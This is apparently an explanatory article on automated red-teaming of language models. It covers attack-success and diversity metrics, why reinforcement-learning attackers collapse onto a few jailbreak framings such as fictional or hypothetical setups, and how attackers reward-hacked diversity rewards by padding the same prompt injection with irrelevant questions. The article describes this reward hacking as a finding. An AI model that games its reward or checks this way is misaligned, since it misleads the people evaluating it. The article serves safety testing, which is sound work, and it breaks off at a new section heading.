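# Prior saturation and novelty collapse in automated red-teaming: why attack diversity decays and how coverage metrics can mislead

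## How an automated red-teaming loop works and what its scores count

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. With language models, the attack is usually text meant to make the model do something its developer trained it not to do. Two kinds of attack dominate the literature. In a jailbreak, the user writes the attack to get an answer the model should refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of treating them as content. People used to do most of this testing by hand. In automated red-teaming, a program writes the attacks. The program is now nearly always another language model, which can produce thousands of them.

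An automated red-teaming program that has found one working attack can keep finding slightly reworded versions of it for as long as it runs, and its count of successes keeps rising. Nobody can tell from that count alone whether the program is discovering new attacks or repeating an old one.

### Once round the loop

A person or another model first sets a goal and a test of success. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns the goal into the attacker's instructions and the test into its reward. One of its sample goals is harmless, which is to get an assistant to persuade the user to exercise daily. The attacker then writes a prompt, and the target, which is the model under test, answers it. If the target is an agent, it instead carries out a task during which it will come across the hostile text.

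Next, a judge decides whether the attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the judge as a function that takes the target's response and the original harmful request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge can be a person, a keyword match or a language model. When the target is an agent, a short program can often check whether it sent the forbidden email. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that all of these are imperfect stand-ins for what the tester cares about. The judge's mistakes carry over into every score calculated from its decisions.

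Many loops then store the successful attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every injection that works, along with the user's task and the attacker's goal, for retraining the target. Other loops show old successes to the attacker as examples, file them in an archive with a slot for each category, or distil them into a library of strategies. Here, "stored samples" means earlier attacks that the loop keeps and reuses in any of these ways. Where the attacker sees them, they shape its next prompt.

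The loop can also feed scores back to the attacker as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a number, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes one such loop. On each pass, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, 1,536 in all, and the judge's success flag is the entire reward. The usual training rule compares each attack's reward with the average for the 16 attacks on the same goal. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, and training makes those 4 more likely and the other 12 less likely. The calculation is the same whether the 4 are separate ideas or one idea in four wordings. Some attacks also work more often than others before training begins, and a model rewarded for success will concentrate on those.

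OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) already described automated attackers as tending either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that fail.

### What the results are for

Developers use the successful attacks to measure and train a target. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenAI attacker model that served both purposes for GPT-5.6. For one evaluation, they ranked a set of its attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.

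A red-teaming test needs varied attacks because a target is only as robust as its weakest point. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) expresses this as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of attacks of class c that the target survives when the attacker does its best within that class. The lowest R(c) among the classes a test tries is never below the lowest R(c) across all classes. So if a target survives 90% of attacks in one class, 80% in another and 30% in a class nobody tried, the test gives a robustness of 80% when the true figure is 30%.

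*JailbreakSkill* (2026) shows how large such a gap can look. It tested 16 methods of rewriting a harmful request separately, giving each method one try per request. The best method succeeded on 54.0% of requests, while at least one of the 16 succeeded on 72.6%. Part of that difference may be luck, since the combined figure allows sixteen tries per request and the single-method figure allows one. Giving the best method sixteen tries would have made the comparison fairer. Still, on one of the two test sets, an average of 10.8 of the 16 methods succeeded on at least one request where all the others failed, which is evidence against the idea that the best method makes the rest redundant.

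Training also needs varied attacks. Tava (2026) writes in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* that an attacker that keeps using similar attacks gives the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from. Similarly, He and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of rephrasings of one attack may fix only a single vulnerability. Wallace and colleagues add the practical benefit that one attacker with many styles spares the developer from building many specialised ones.

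Measurement needs only one successful attack per weakness, so repeats waste budget. When the attacks are used for training, the proportion of each kind also matters, because a model that sees one attack nine hundred times and another once will mostly learn about the first.

### Four meanings of "diversity"

When a paper reports the diversity of its attacks, "diversity" can refer to variety in the wording, the topic or category of harm, the strategy, or the weakness in the target that the attack exploits. A set of attacks can be very diverse in one of these senses and barely diverse in another.

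A library runs a chatbot whose one rule is never to reveal how a novel ends. Four messages get it to break this rule. The first claims to come from the head librarian and asks how a detective story ends. The second repeats the first almost word for word but asks about a sea story. The third is long and formal, claims to come from the detective story's publisher, and shares almost no phrases with the others. The fourth proposes a quiz in which the detective story's ending is the answer.

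The four messages count as three by wording, since two are near-copies. They count as two by topic, with the sea story on its own. They also count as two by strategy, which is the way an attack works on the target, whatever its wording or goal, but the groups are different: three messages claim authority, and the quiz is on its own. If the library's programmer then discovers that the chatbot applies its rule only to messages containing the word "spoiler", which none of the four contained, all four exploited the same weakness and one repair stops them all.

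Wording is the easiest of these to measure by machine. Some researchers count the words that attacks share. Others use an encoder model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get lists pointing in similar directions. The embedding distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. This distance is 0 when the directions coincide and grows as they diverge. Tava averages it over all pairs of attacks written for the same goal, which excludes differences in topic but still counts differences in wording. He and colleagues warn that when the goals vary, details of the task, such as email addresses and account numbers, dominate comparisons of whole attacks. An encoder could well place the publisher's letter far from the head librarian's note, even though both use the same trick.

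Counting strategies requires sorting attacks by how they work, using a list of strategies or a model that proposes one, and either can be wrong. Weaknesses are harder to count because they lie inside the target. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) took, for each type of jailbreak, the average difference between a model's internal activations on requests with the jailbreak and on the same requests without it. They then subtracted one type's difference while the model was processing a successful attack of another type. In many cases the model went back to refusing, even when the text of the two types had nothing in common. They conclude that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism. The models were small, between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and a shared component may not be the whole cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume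 that twenty strategies exploit twenty separate weaknesses.

### What each score counts

The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), which has at least two meanings. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attacks that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds within k tries, which Damianakis and Psounis write as ASR@k.

The success rate per attack can differ widely from the share of rounds with at least one success. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran an existing attacker for 200 rounds of ten attacks each. Only 11% of the attacks succeeded, but 44% of the rounds contained a success. If each attack had succeeded independently with probability 0.11, about 69% of the rounds would have contained one (1 − 0.89¹⁰), so the successes were clustered, and some rounds were presumably much easier than others. A larger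 sample can't make a one-try attack success rate (ASR) comparable to a best-of-many ASR, a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues liken to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another.

Coverage is the share of categories on a fixed list in which at least one attack has succeeded. A successful attack is novel if no earlier successful attack used the same strategy, and the novelty rate is the share of successes in a given stretch of the run that are novel. Many papers use a looser version of novelty that compares each attack with past ones by wording or embedding. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), rewards based on such comparisons can promote variety early on and then weaken as training proceeds.

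A hypothetical example shows what attack success rate (ASR) leaves out. Three attackers each make 2,000 attempts against the same target, and each succeeds 1,000 times. The tester has a list of 25 strategies.

| Attacker | ASR per attempt | Strategies among the 1,000 successes | Coverage of the list | Chance that two random successes share a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 4% | 100% |
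| B | 50% | 20, used 50 times each | 80% | 5% |
| C | 50% | 20, one used 981 times and the others once each | 80% | 96% |

ASR doesn't distinguish between A, B and C. Coverage distinguishes A from the other two but is the same for B and C, which is appropriate for measuring the target, since both found twenty techniques that worked. As training data, however, C's successful attacks are hardly better than A's. Because coverage counts a technique once however often it recurs, Damianakis and Psounis also report how much the sets of techniques in two successful attacks differ on average, a measure similar to the one in the last column.

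Even the full table doesn't show when B found each strategy. If we divide B's successes, in order, into ten blocks of 100, B may have found two new strategies in every block, or it may have found all twenty in the first block and repeated them in the other nine. The totals are the same either way, but in the second case the novelty rate drops from 20% to zero while attacks keep succeeding at the same rate.

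### When successes continue and discoveries stop

That second history is an example of novelty collapse, in which the rate of new strategies falls while the loop keeps finding successful attacks. Prior saturation means that the stored samples already account for nearly everything the loop newly finds. The two often occur together, but an attacker that stores nothing can still collapse onto a single trick. Neither term is standard. Most papers use "mode collapse" or "diversity loss", Tava uses "attacker diversity reduction", and Wallace and colleagues write that strong attackers "should not collapse to a single style of attack".

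When the number of strategies stops growing, the stored samples may be the cause. Showing the attacker the same few old successes on every pass prompts it to write variations on them, so emptying the store or filling it differently should produce new strategies. Damianakis and Psounis ran something close to this test, using one attacker model against one target, Qwen3.6-35B, in two searches. In the first, the attacker reworked a single well-known attack, which is similar to having one item in the store. The successes showed 20 of 34 possible techniques, and all 20 had appeared by the hundredth attempt per scenario. In the second, the attacker wrote a new attack for each entry in a taxonomy and then reworked the failures. This search had found 24 techniques by attempt 100 and 31 by attempt 529. Someone who saw only the first search level off, with hundreds of attempts still to run, might have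 concluded that no other techniques would work on the target. The attacker's habits can't explain the difference either, because the same model wrote the attacks in both searches.

In other cases, the attacker's habits are the cause. It writes the same few kinds of attack whatever the store contains, so the remedy is a different attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave two attackers, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5, the same tools and had them try to make the same coding agent leak data in ten test scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. The study counted successful injections rather than strategies, but the results still imply that the agent had weaknesses left when GPT-5.5 stopped finding them.

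The remaining possibility is that the target has no undiscovered weaknesses left. If it has no weaknesses at all, no attack will succeed, but a weak attacker could get the same result against a vulnerable target. If the target has exactly one weakness, an excellent attacker will succeed a thousand times with a single strategy. Its results will look just like A's in the table, although here the target is the reason for the lack of variety. Swapping the store or the attacker can reveal other weaknesses. If the swap turns up nothing, that result covers only the searches tried so far, so it gives the tester somewhat better grounds, but not proof, for thinking that the target has no other weaknesses.

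## A training experiment in which attacks became more successful and more alike

Training can make an attacker's prompts much less varied. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reported an early example, in which one language model wrote questions meant to draw offensive replies from a DeepMind chatbot. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of the questions worked. Afterward more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The "invisible" run used the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human testers. The prompt-writing model in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) collapsed in the same way when its reward no longer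 included a term for variety.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in far more capable attackers. In November 2026, Tava set out to reproduce their finding and measure how much variety disappears with each update.

### Two models that train in turn

Tava's attacker is Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Its target is the smaller Phi-4-mini, which Tava calls the defender because it is also trained. The goals come from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and the attacker trains on 96 of them. The attacker's instructions include the goal and describe the task as part of an authorised safety evaluation, but they contain no strategies or examples, so the attacker has to choose its own method of attack.

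In each round, the attacker twice writes 16 attacks per goal and trains on up to 512 of the results, with success as its only reward. The defender then trains once on pairs of answers that favour a short refusal over the harmful reply it gave, mixed with harmless requests that it should keep answering. Each run has 12 rounds, which makes 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. Tava did three runs with different random seeds.

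After every update the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals outside its training set. From these Tava calculated Attack Diversity Retention (ADR):

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average embedding distance over all pairs of valid attacks on goal b after update u, and d_b(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means the attacks on a given goal are as spread out as they were before training. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, an ADR of 0.60.

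Before training, Tava also set a criterion for concluding that diversity had fallen. The ADR and its entire 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, a loss of more than a quarter. A broken attacker that printed the same gibberish every time would easily meet that requirement, so Tava added five more. First-attempt success had to rise by at least ten percentage points, the attacks had to cover at least 90% of the goals, and at most 5% of the attacks could be invalid. The defender had to have trained at least twice, and its refusals of harmless requests could not rise by more than five percentage points.

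### More success, less spread

All three attackers lost more than a third of their spread, while their success climbed from almost nothing.

| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | ADR at round 12, matched for length | First-attempt success, untrained → round 12 | Growth in attack length | Hypothetical framing among successes, last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% | ×1.89 | 79% |
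| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% | ×1.16 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% | ×2.07 | 32% |

First-attempt success is the share of the 26 goals on which the first attack worked. Tava scored it against the original Phi-4-mini, so changes in the defender don't affect it. Another batch from the same three trained attackers gave 73%, 58% and 81%. With only 26 goals, each one shifts the score by about four percentage points. Success within eight tries is uninformative by the end of training, because every attacker then beat the original model on every goal. The defender's training didn't keep pace with the attackers'. The median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three.

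All three runs met the criterion at round 12 and none met it earlier, although run 1 missed it at round 8 only because its interval reached 0.754. The choice of stopping point could have affected this result. Tava decided to stop after seeing the results of update 22, when the intervals in all three runs happened to lie below 0.75, and ADR varies considerably between updates (in run 1 it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two). The decline in ADR seems more reliable than the result on the criterion, since ADR had first dipped below 0.75 ten to twelve updates before that decision. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 26 goals, so they reflect how much the result depends on the choice of goals, not how much a fourth run might differ. Tava did not score the 208 AdvBench goals reserved for a final test.

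### In what sense the attacks became alike

To see what the attackers had converged on, Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven families by comparing each attack's embedding with seven short descriptions. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attacker's successes, 14% of those in the first three updates and 63% of those in the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the content as a translation, a list or a piece of code, fell from 65% to 16%.

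The starting figure of zero is based on only 20 successes, and the 63% combines three runs that ended quite differently. Run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in one family, while in run 3 the four largest families had 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. Yet both runs ended with an ADR of 0.63, so ADR doesn't simply measure how many strategies the attacker uses or how evenly it uses them.

A follow-up from the same month, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, helps explain this. Tava re-examined the three runs and found that in one, the families had become more evenly balanced during training. Even in that run, the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same goal had dropped from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacker still had several kinds of attack, but fewer versions of each.

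A tester who relied on word overlap would have reported no loss of diversity. The follow-up also compared attacks by the three-word sequences they share, and in three new runs that measure stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. But by the last updates of the new run with the original training settings, between 83% and 88% of the attacks began with the same four words.

A coverage score would not have shown this loss of diversity either. The 541 successes from the first three updates, pooled over the first three runs, already include all seven families. Coverage would have reached 100% almost at once and stayed there, even as two of the families nearly disappeared from later successes.

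No person checked the family labels, and they come from the same encoder as the distances, so the two kinds of evidence aren't independent. Seven broad families are also too few to show whether the attackers stopped finding new strategies. The study does show successful attacks concentrating in fewer kinds and fewer versions, which is related to novelty collapse but easier to detect.

### Longer attacks look more alike

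The increase in attack length could explain part of the fall in ADR. Even before training, the embedding distance between long attacks was smaller (about 0.20) than between short ones (about 0.25). Attacks about doubled in length in runs 1 and 3, so ADR would have dropped somewhat even if the attackers had kept using the same range of ideas.

Tava therefore recalculated ADR by comparing only pairs of similar length. The final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so the adjustment removed about a fifth to a quarter of the fall. The adjustment mattered more in earlier rounds: at round 8, run 3's ADR was 0.79 before it and 0.99 after, so length accounted for almost all of the run's apparent loss up to then.

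The adjustment is rough, because the top length band has no upper limit and most of the late attacks in runs 1 and 3 fall into it. At the final checks, all the matched intervals lie below 1, but none lies entirely below 0.75. Run 2 is better evidence than the adjustment, because its attacks grew only 16% longer and it still lost as much spread as the other two.

### Why a reward for success narrows an attacker

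When the training rule compares an attack with the others on the same goal, the result is a number called the group-relative advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + η)

The reward r_i is 1 if attack i succeeds and 0 if it fails, r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.87. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal.

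An idealised version of the problem shows where such a reward leads. Let p0(y) be the original model's probability of writing attack y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the chance that y succeeds. The aim is to maximise average success minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the original model:

Σ p(y)·r(y) − β·Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/p0(y))

The probabilities have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines by adding a multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives r(y) − β(log(p(y)/p0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0. Rearranging gives the optimum:

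p(y) ∝ p0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

A small β magnifies differences in success rate, because the success rate is divided by β inside an exponent. If two styles of attack start out equally common, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 59%, the better style is exp(0.01/β) times as common as the other at the optimum. With β = 0.005, the weight Tava used, that is about 7.4 to 1. With β = 0.1, the weight Bullwinkel and colleagues used for their attackers, it is 1.1 to 1. If the gap were ten points, the ratio would be nearly 500 million to 1 at β = 0.005 and 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, so a better optimiser would not prevent it.

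These ratios are illustrative, because Tava's training rule uses the advantage rather than the raw success rate. With success near 60%, σ is about 0.49, and dividing by it roughly doubles every gap. On its own, that would turn 7.4 to 1 into nearly 60 to 1. The penalty in the real rule also behaves differently from the one above. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) finds that the optimum for this family of rules doesn't have the exponential form, although it still favours whatever earns more reward. And 24 updates may not be enough to bring an attacker close to its optimum.

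If two styles succeed equally often, the exponential terms cancel and the idealised optimum keeps them in their original proportions, whatever β is. Any further narrowing between them has to come from the training process. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes how this happens in models that learn to solve mathematics problems. Each update uses only a small sample, and two equally common styles will split a batch of 16 evenly only about one time in five. Otherwise one style turns up more often, receives more of the positive advantage, and becomes a little more likely to turn up next time. A style that has sunk to 1% appears in only about 15% of batches, so it rarely has a chance to recover. In a toy model with three equally correct answers, training settled on an arbitrary one. Lochab and colleagues leave the drift penalty out of their analysis, and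 a penalty would slow this process. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different analysis, which treats the randomness of small batches as a drift that continues until one or a few solutions remain.

Chance and a head start alone don't explain the results for Tava's attackers well. They would have favoured format transformation, which supplied more than half of the successes at the first update of every run. Hypothetical framing overtook it despite making up only 7% or 8% of attacks in the first three updates. During those updates it made up 18%, 15% and 11% of the successes, so it succeeded 1.3 to 2.7 times as often as the average attack, and the formula magnifies gaps of this kind. Chance may still help explain why hypothetical framing ended at 79% in one run and 32% in another.

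If success drives the mix, a family that does well at one update should grow at the next, but the follow-up found almost no such correlation in the three original runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). Tava also did not change the reward to see whether the narrowing would stop. In addition, a single classifier decided every success. If it too readily counts answers written as fiction as successes, the attacker may have learnt to exploit a weakness in the classifier rather than in the defender.

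The early rise in diversity in two of the runs is harder to explain. ADR rose to 1.41 after one update in run 1 and to 1.66 after two updates in run 2. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a possible reason. In its model, training gradually shifts the mix towards more successful strategies, so variety rises before it falls if those strategies start out rare. For example, if a better style begins at 5% of attacks and the old favourite makes up the other 95%, the attacks are most mixed when the better style reaches 50% on its way to dominance. Hypothetical framing did start out rare, but it was just as rare in run 3, which had no such rise. ADR also varied so much between runs in the first two updates that the early rises may be due entirely to chance.

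### With the defender held fixed

The original study had no run with a frozen defender, so the narrowing may have happened because the defender learned to refuse successive attacks, leaving fewer that worked. The follow-up added the missing run. The attacker that faced a frozen defender narrowed sooner, with an ADR of 0.496 at update 12, against 0.891 for an attacker whose defender kept learning. By update 24 the values were close, at 0.519 and 0.552. A learning defender seems to delay the loss of diversity without preventing it, at least when its updates are as small as these.

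The delay is probably shorter than the gap at update 12 implies. Each figure comes from a single run, and 0.891 was unusually high. The three original runs, which also had learning defenders, were at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same point. The two new runs already differed by 0.16 at update 2, before the first defender update, when their settings were still identical. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the delay, because the attacker in Perez and colleagues' experiment also collapsed against a fixed target chatbot.

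A third run halved the attacker's learning rate, which delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. Its ADR was 0.995 at update 12, when only 16% of its attacks were succeeding, compared with 50% in the run with the full learning rate and a learning defender. By update 24, its ADR was 0.705. When Tava compared the runs at similar success rates, between 40% and 60%, the slower attacker was less varied than the faster one, though only a few checkpoints fall in that range. Comparing two attackers' diversity after the same number of updates can therefore make a method seem to preserve variety when it has only slowed learning.

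In every update of the three original runs, the successful attacks on a goal were closer together than the full set of attacks on that goal. This was true even at the first update, before the attacker had learnt anything. A rule that pushes the attacker towards its successes therefore pushes it towards a narrower set of attacks from the beginning.

### Random wording and the same few stories

Training can make an attacker too predictable, so Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two ways to force some randomness back in. They trained three versions of a Qwen2.5-14B attacker for 200 steps against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. The first version used neither method. The second was trained with a bonus for keeping its first five tokens (words or pieces of words) unpredictable. The third was trained with a method that rebalances each update to keep overall unpredictability level. Each attacker then wrote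 eight attacks per test goal.

The bonus improved both diversity metrics. Self-BLEU, a measure of how many phrases the attacks share, fell from 0.42 to 0.30, and the average embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34. But attack success also fell, from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacker write nonsense. The rebalancing method kept success at 83.8% but left the embedding distance unchanged.

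Bullwinkel and colleagues then read the attacks. Nearly all of those produced without a remedy or with rebalancing presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. Attacks produced with the bonus also involved documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultants, but each still placed the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. The attacker's wording had become more varied, but its strategy had barely changed. The researchers think a remedy has to act on strategies directly, either by rewarding new ones or by giving the attacker different instructions.

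Their comparison doesn't include an untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety training removed, and the judgement about strategies rests on their own reading. Besides rewarding harmful answers, they rewarded the attacker for following the strategy in its instructions, which may have contributed to the similarity. Tava's attacker had no strategy to follow. However, their attacks became less varied even with a drift penalty twenty times as heavy as Tava's and a graded reward instead of a yes-or-no one, so the effect doesn't depend on Tava's particular settings.

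Models trained against such narrow attackers may also have learned a narrow defense. In separate experiments, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender in alternation with the 14-billion-parameter attacker. The success rate of attacks from WildGuardTest, a standard test set, fell from 23.7% to 1.7%. The success rate of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are jailbreaks that people had circulated online, fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender had seen too few kinds of attack. Testing this would require training a second defender against an equally strong but more varied attacker, which they did not have.

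## Attackers that earned diversity rewards by rewording the same attack

When rewarding success makes attacks alike, the obvious remedy is to reward diversity too. An attacker can earn that reward by finding new strategies, or by changing whatever the diversity measure responds to. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tried several diversity rewards on an attacker that writes indirect prompt injections. Its diversity scores improved every time, but when they read the attacks, they often found the same strategy as before.

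### Better scores, same attack

The attacker, RL-Hammer, receives a task such as unlocking the user's front door and has to phrase it so that an AI agent that reads it will carry it out. When success was the only reward, the attacker converged on one pattern for nearly every task. Sometimes it put the same sentences before and after each task, so a tester could have used that template without the trained model. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns, one polite and another commanding. The targets were therefore vulnerable to more than one approach, so the lack of variety within a run came from the training.

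Wen and colleagues then added a reward for low similarity between attacks, measured in one of four ways. The first, BLEU, counts shared word sequences. The second, BERTScore, matches each word in one text with the word closest to it in meaning in the other. The third was the cosine similarity of the attacks' embeddings. For the fourth, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether two attacks used different strategies. Another run combined BLEU with embedding similarity.

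| Added reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | Judged to share a strategy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (bare tasks, no attack) | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Strategy judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
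| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Lower similarity means more variety, so every reward improved the measure it was based on, and the attacks succeeded almost as often. But the changes to the attacks were superficial. With the BLEU reward, the attacker varied its letter case and swapped words. With the embedding reward, it opened each attack with an irrelevant question, such as one about socks or a farmer's wristwatch, and then gave the same injection. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

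A careful reader could have detected the rewording in the BLEU run from the table, because embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72 while BLEU fell almost to zero. The table gives no sign of it in the embedding run, where all four similarity scores fell and the strategy judge rarely labeled two attacks the same.

The row for bare tasks suggests why the judge failed. A bare task uses no attack strategy, so any two are alike in that respect, yet the judge labeled nearly every pair different. It seems to have responded to differences in content, which an irrelevant question is enough to create. Its instructions also stated that both texts had the same goal, which can't have been true of the bare tasks, given how few words they shared.

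Wen and colleagues don't report how many strategies appeared with and without each reward, so their conclusion depends on their reading of the attacks. The target may also have made the tricks unusually easy to use. The 31% success rate for bare tasks matches the rate they report elsewhere for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an easy target. An attack on such a model can probably include a lot of padding and still work, whereas padding might make an attack on a well-defended model fail.

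### What the measures respond to

The tricks follow from how the measures work. Self-BLEU applies BLEU to a whole set of N texts by comparing each with all the others:

BLEU(x, R) = b · exp((1/K) · Σ_n log p_n), for n = 1 to K

Self-BLEU = (1/N) · Σ_i BLEU(x_i, all the other texts)

Here p_n is the share of the n-word sequences in text x that also occur in the reference texts R, and b lowers the score of texts shorter than the references. Self-BLEU detects templates and near-copies well, but it ignores meaning. If the comparison is case-sensitive, "Please water the ferns" and "PLEASE WATER THE FERNS" have no words in common, so Self-BLEU treats them as completely different.

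The mean pairwise embedding distance, on which Tava's ADR is based, compares content instead:

D = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(φ(x_i), φ(x_j))]

Here φ(x) is the embedding of text x. This measure can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. It would probably rate "Why do cats purr? Please water the ferns" and "Who invented the zip? Please water the ferns" as different because they mention different subjects, even though they make the same request in the same way.

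*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how much subject matter and attack strategy affect embeddings, using 50 harmful requests, two encoders and two lists of strategies. Changing only the strategy lowered the average similarity between prompts by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker rewarded for embedding distance therefore gains about two to five times as much from a new subject as from a new strategy. Even if its task is fixed, it can introduce a new subject by adding irrelevant text, as RL-Hammer did.

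Averages can also hide repetition. Suppose an attacker writes one attack 50 times and an unrelated attack 50 times. The mean distance is about 0.51, which looks respectable. The distance to the nearest earlier attack exposes the copies:

d(x_t) = 1 − max_{s<t} cos(φ(x_s), φ(x_t))

This reward is zero for 98 of the 100 attacks. However, it can undervalue a new idea in familiar wording. For example, "Please water the ferns, the landlord insists" appeals to authority, while "Please water the ferns, and I'll bake you a cake" offers a bribe. An encoder would probably place them close together, so whichever came second would earn little.

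Token entropy describes the attacker's choices instead of its finished texts:

H = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)

At each position, p(v) is the probability that the attacker will write token v next, and the entropy is usually averaged over positions. Falling entropy suggests that the attacker is becoming more predictable, but it doesn't distinguish important choices from trivial ones. An even choice between "Please water the ferns" and "Kindly water the ferns" has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, the same as an even choice between the landlord and the cake.

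The Vendi score estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains. It starts from an N × N table of similarities, with 1 for each text compared with itself. Dividing the table by N and finding its eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1, gives:

V = exp(−Σ_i λ_i · log λ_i)

The Vendi score for N texts is 1 if they are all identical and N if no two are at all similar. For the attacker with two repeated attacks, it is 2. The score also separates sets with nearly the same mean distance. If 100 attacks form ten equal, unrelated groups of copies, the mean distance is 0.91. With twenty groups it is 0.96, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20. But the score's accuracy depends on the similarities used to compute it. If they are based on shared words, "Please water the ferns" and its French translation, "Veuillez arroser les fougères", count as two distinct texts.

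### Why PISmith's entropy bonus fades

Randomness has a different use early in training, when an attacker may have almost no successes to learn from. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) trained attackers against strong defences that blocked nearly every early attempt. Under standard training, the attacker overfitted to the few prompts that worked, and its next attempts resembled them. Its entropy fell, and it stopped exploring before it had found a broadly effective attack.

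PISmith therefore adds an entropy bonus, but only while entropy is below a cap, for example 0.5. Without the cap, the bonus would overwhelm the weak signal from rare successes and push the attacker into incoherent text. The weight of the bonus depends on r̄, the average reward at the current step, which is the share of attacks that succeed:

β(r̄) = β_base + (β_max − β_base) · (τ − r̄)/τ, if r̄ < τ

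β(r̄) = β_base, if r̄ ≥ τ

If the threshold τ were 0.4, the weight would be at its maximum with no successes, halfway to its base level at a 20% success rate, and at its base level from 40% upwards. When few attacks work, the attacker has little worth repeating, and varied attempts improve its chances of finding an attack that works. Once many attacks work, the same bonus would push the attacker away from successful wording, so Yin and colleagues reduce the bonus to let the attacker reuse what works.

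Against one defended model, the full method succeeded on 87% of single attempts, averaged over 13 test sets, but only 9% without the entropy bonus. However, the bonus weakens at the stage when Tava's attackers became less varied, after they had begun to succeed. A tester who wants many strategies needs another way to encourage them from then on. More entropy might not help, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their entropy bonus changed the setting of the stories more than the strategy behind them.

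### Comparing each attack with earlier ones

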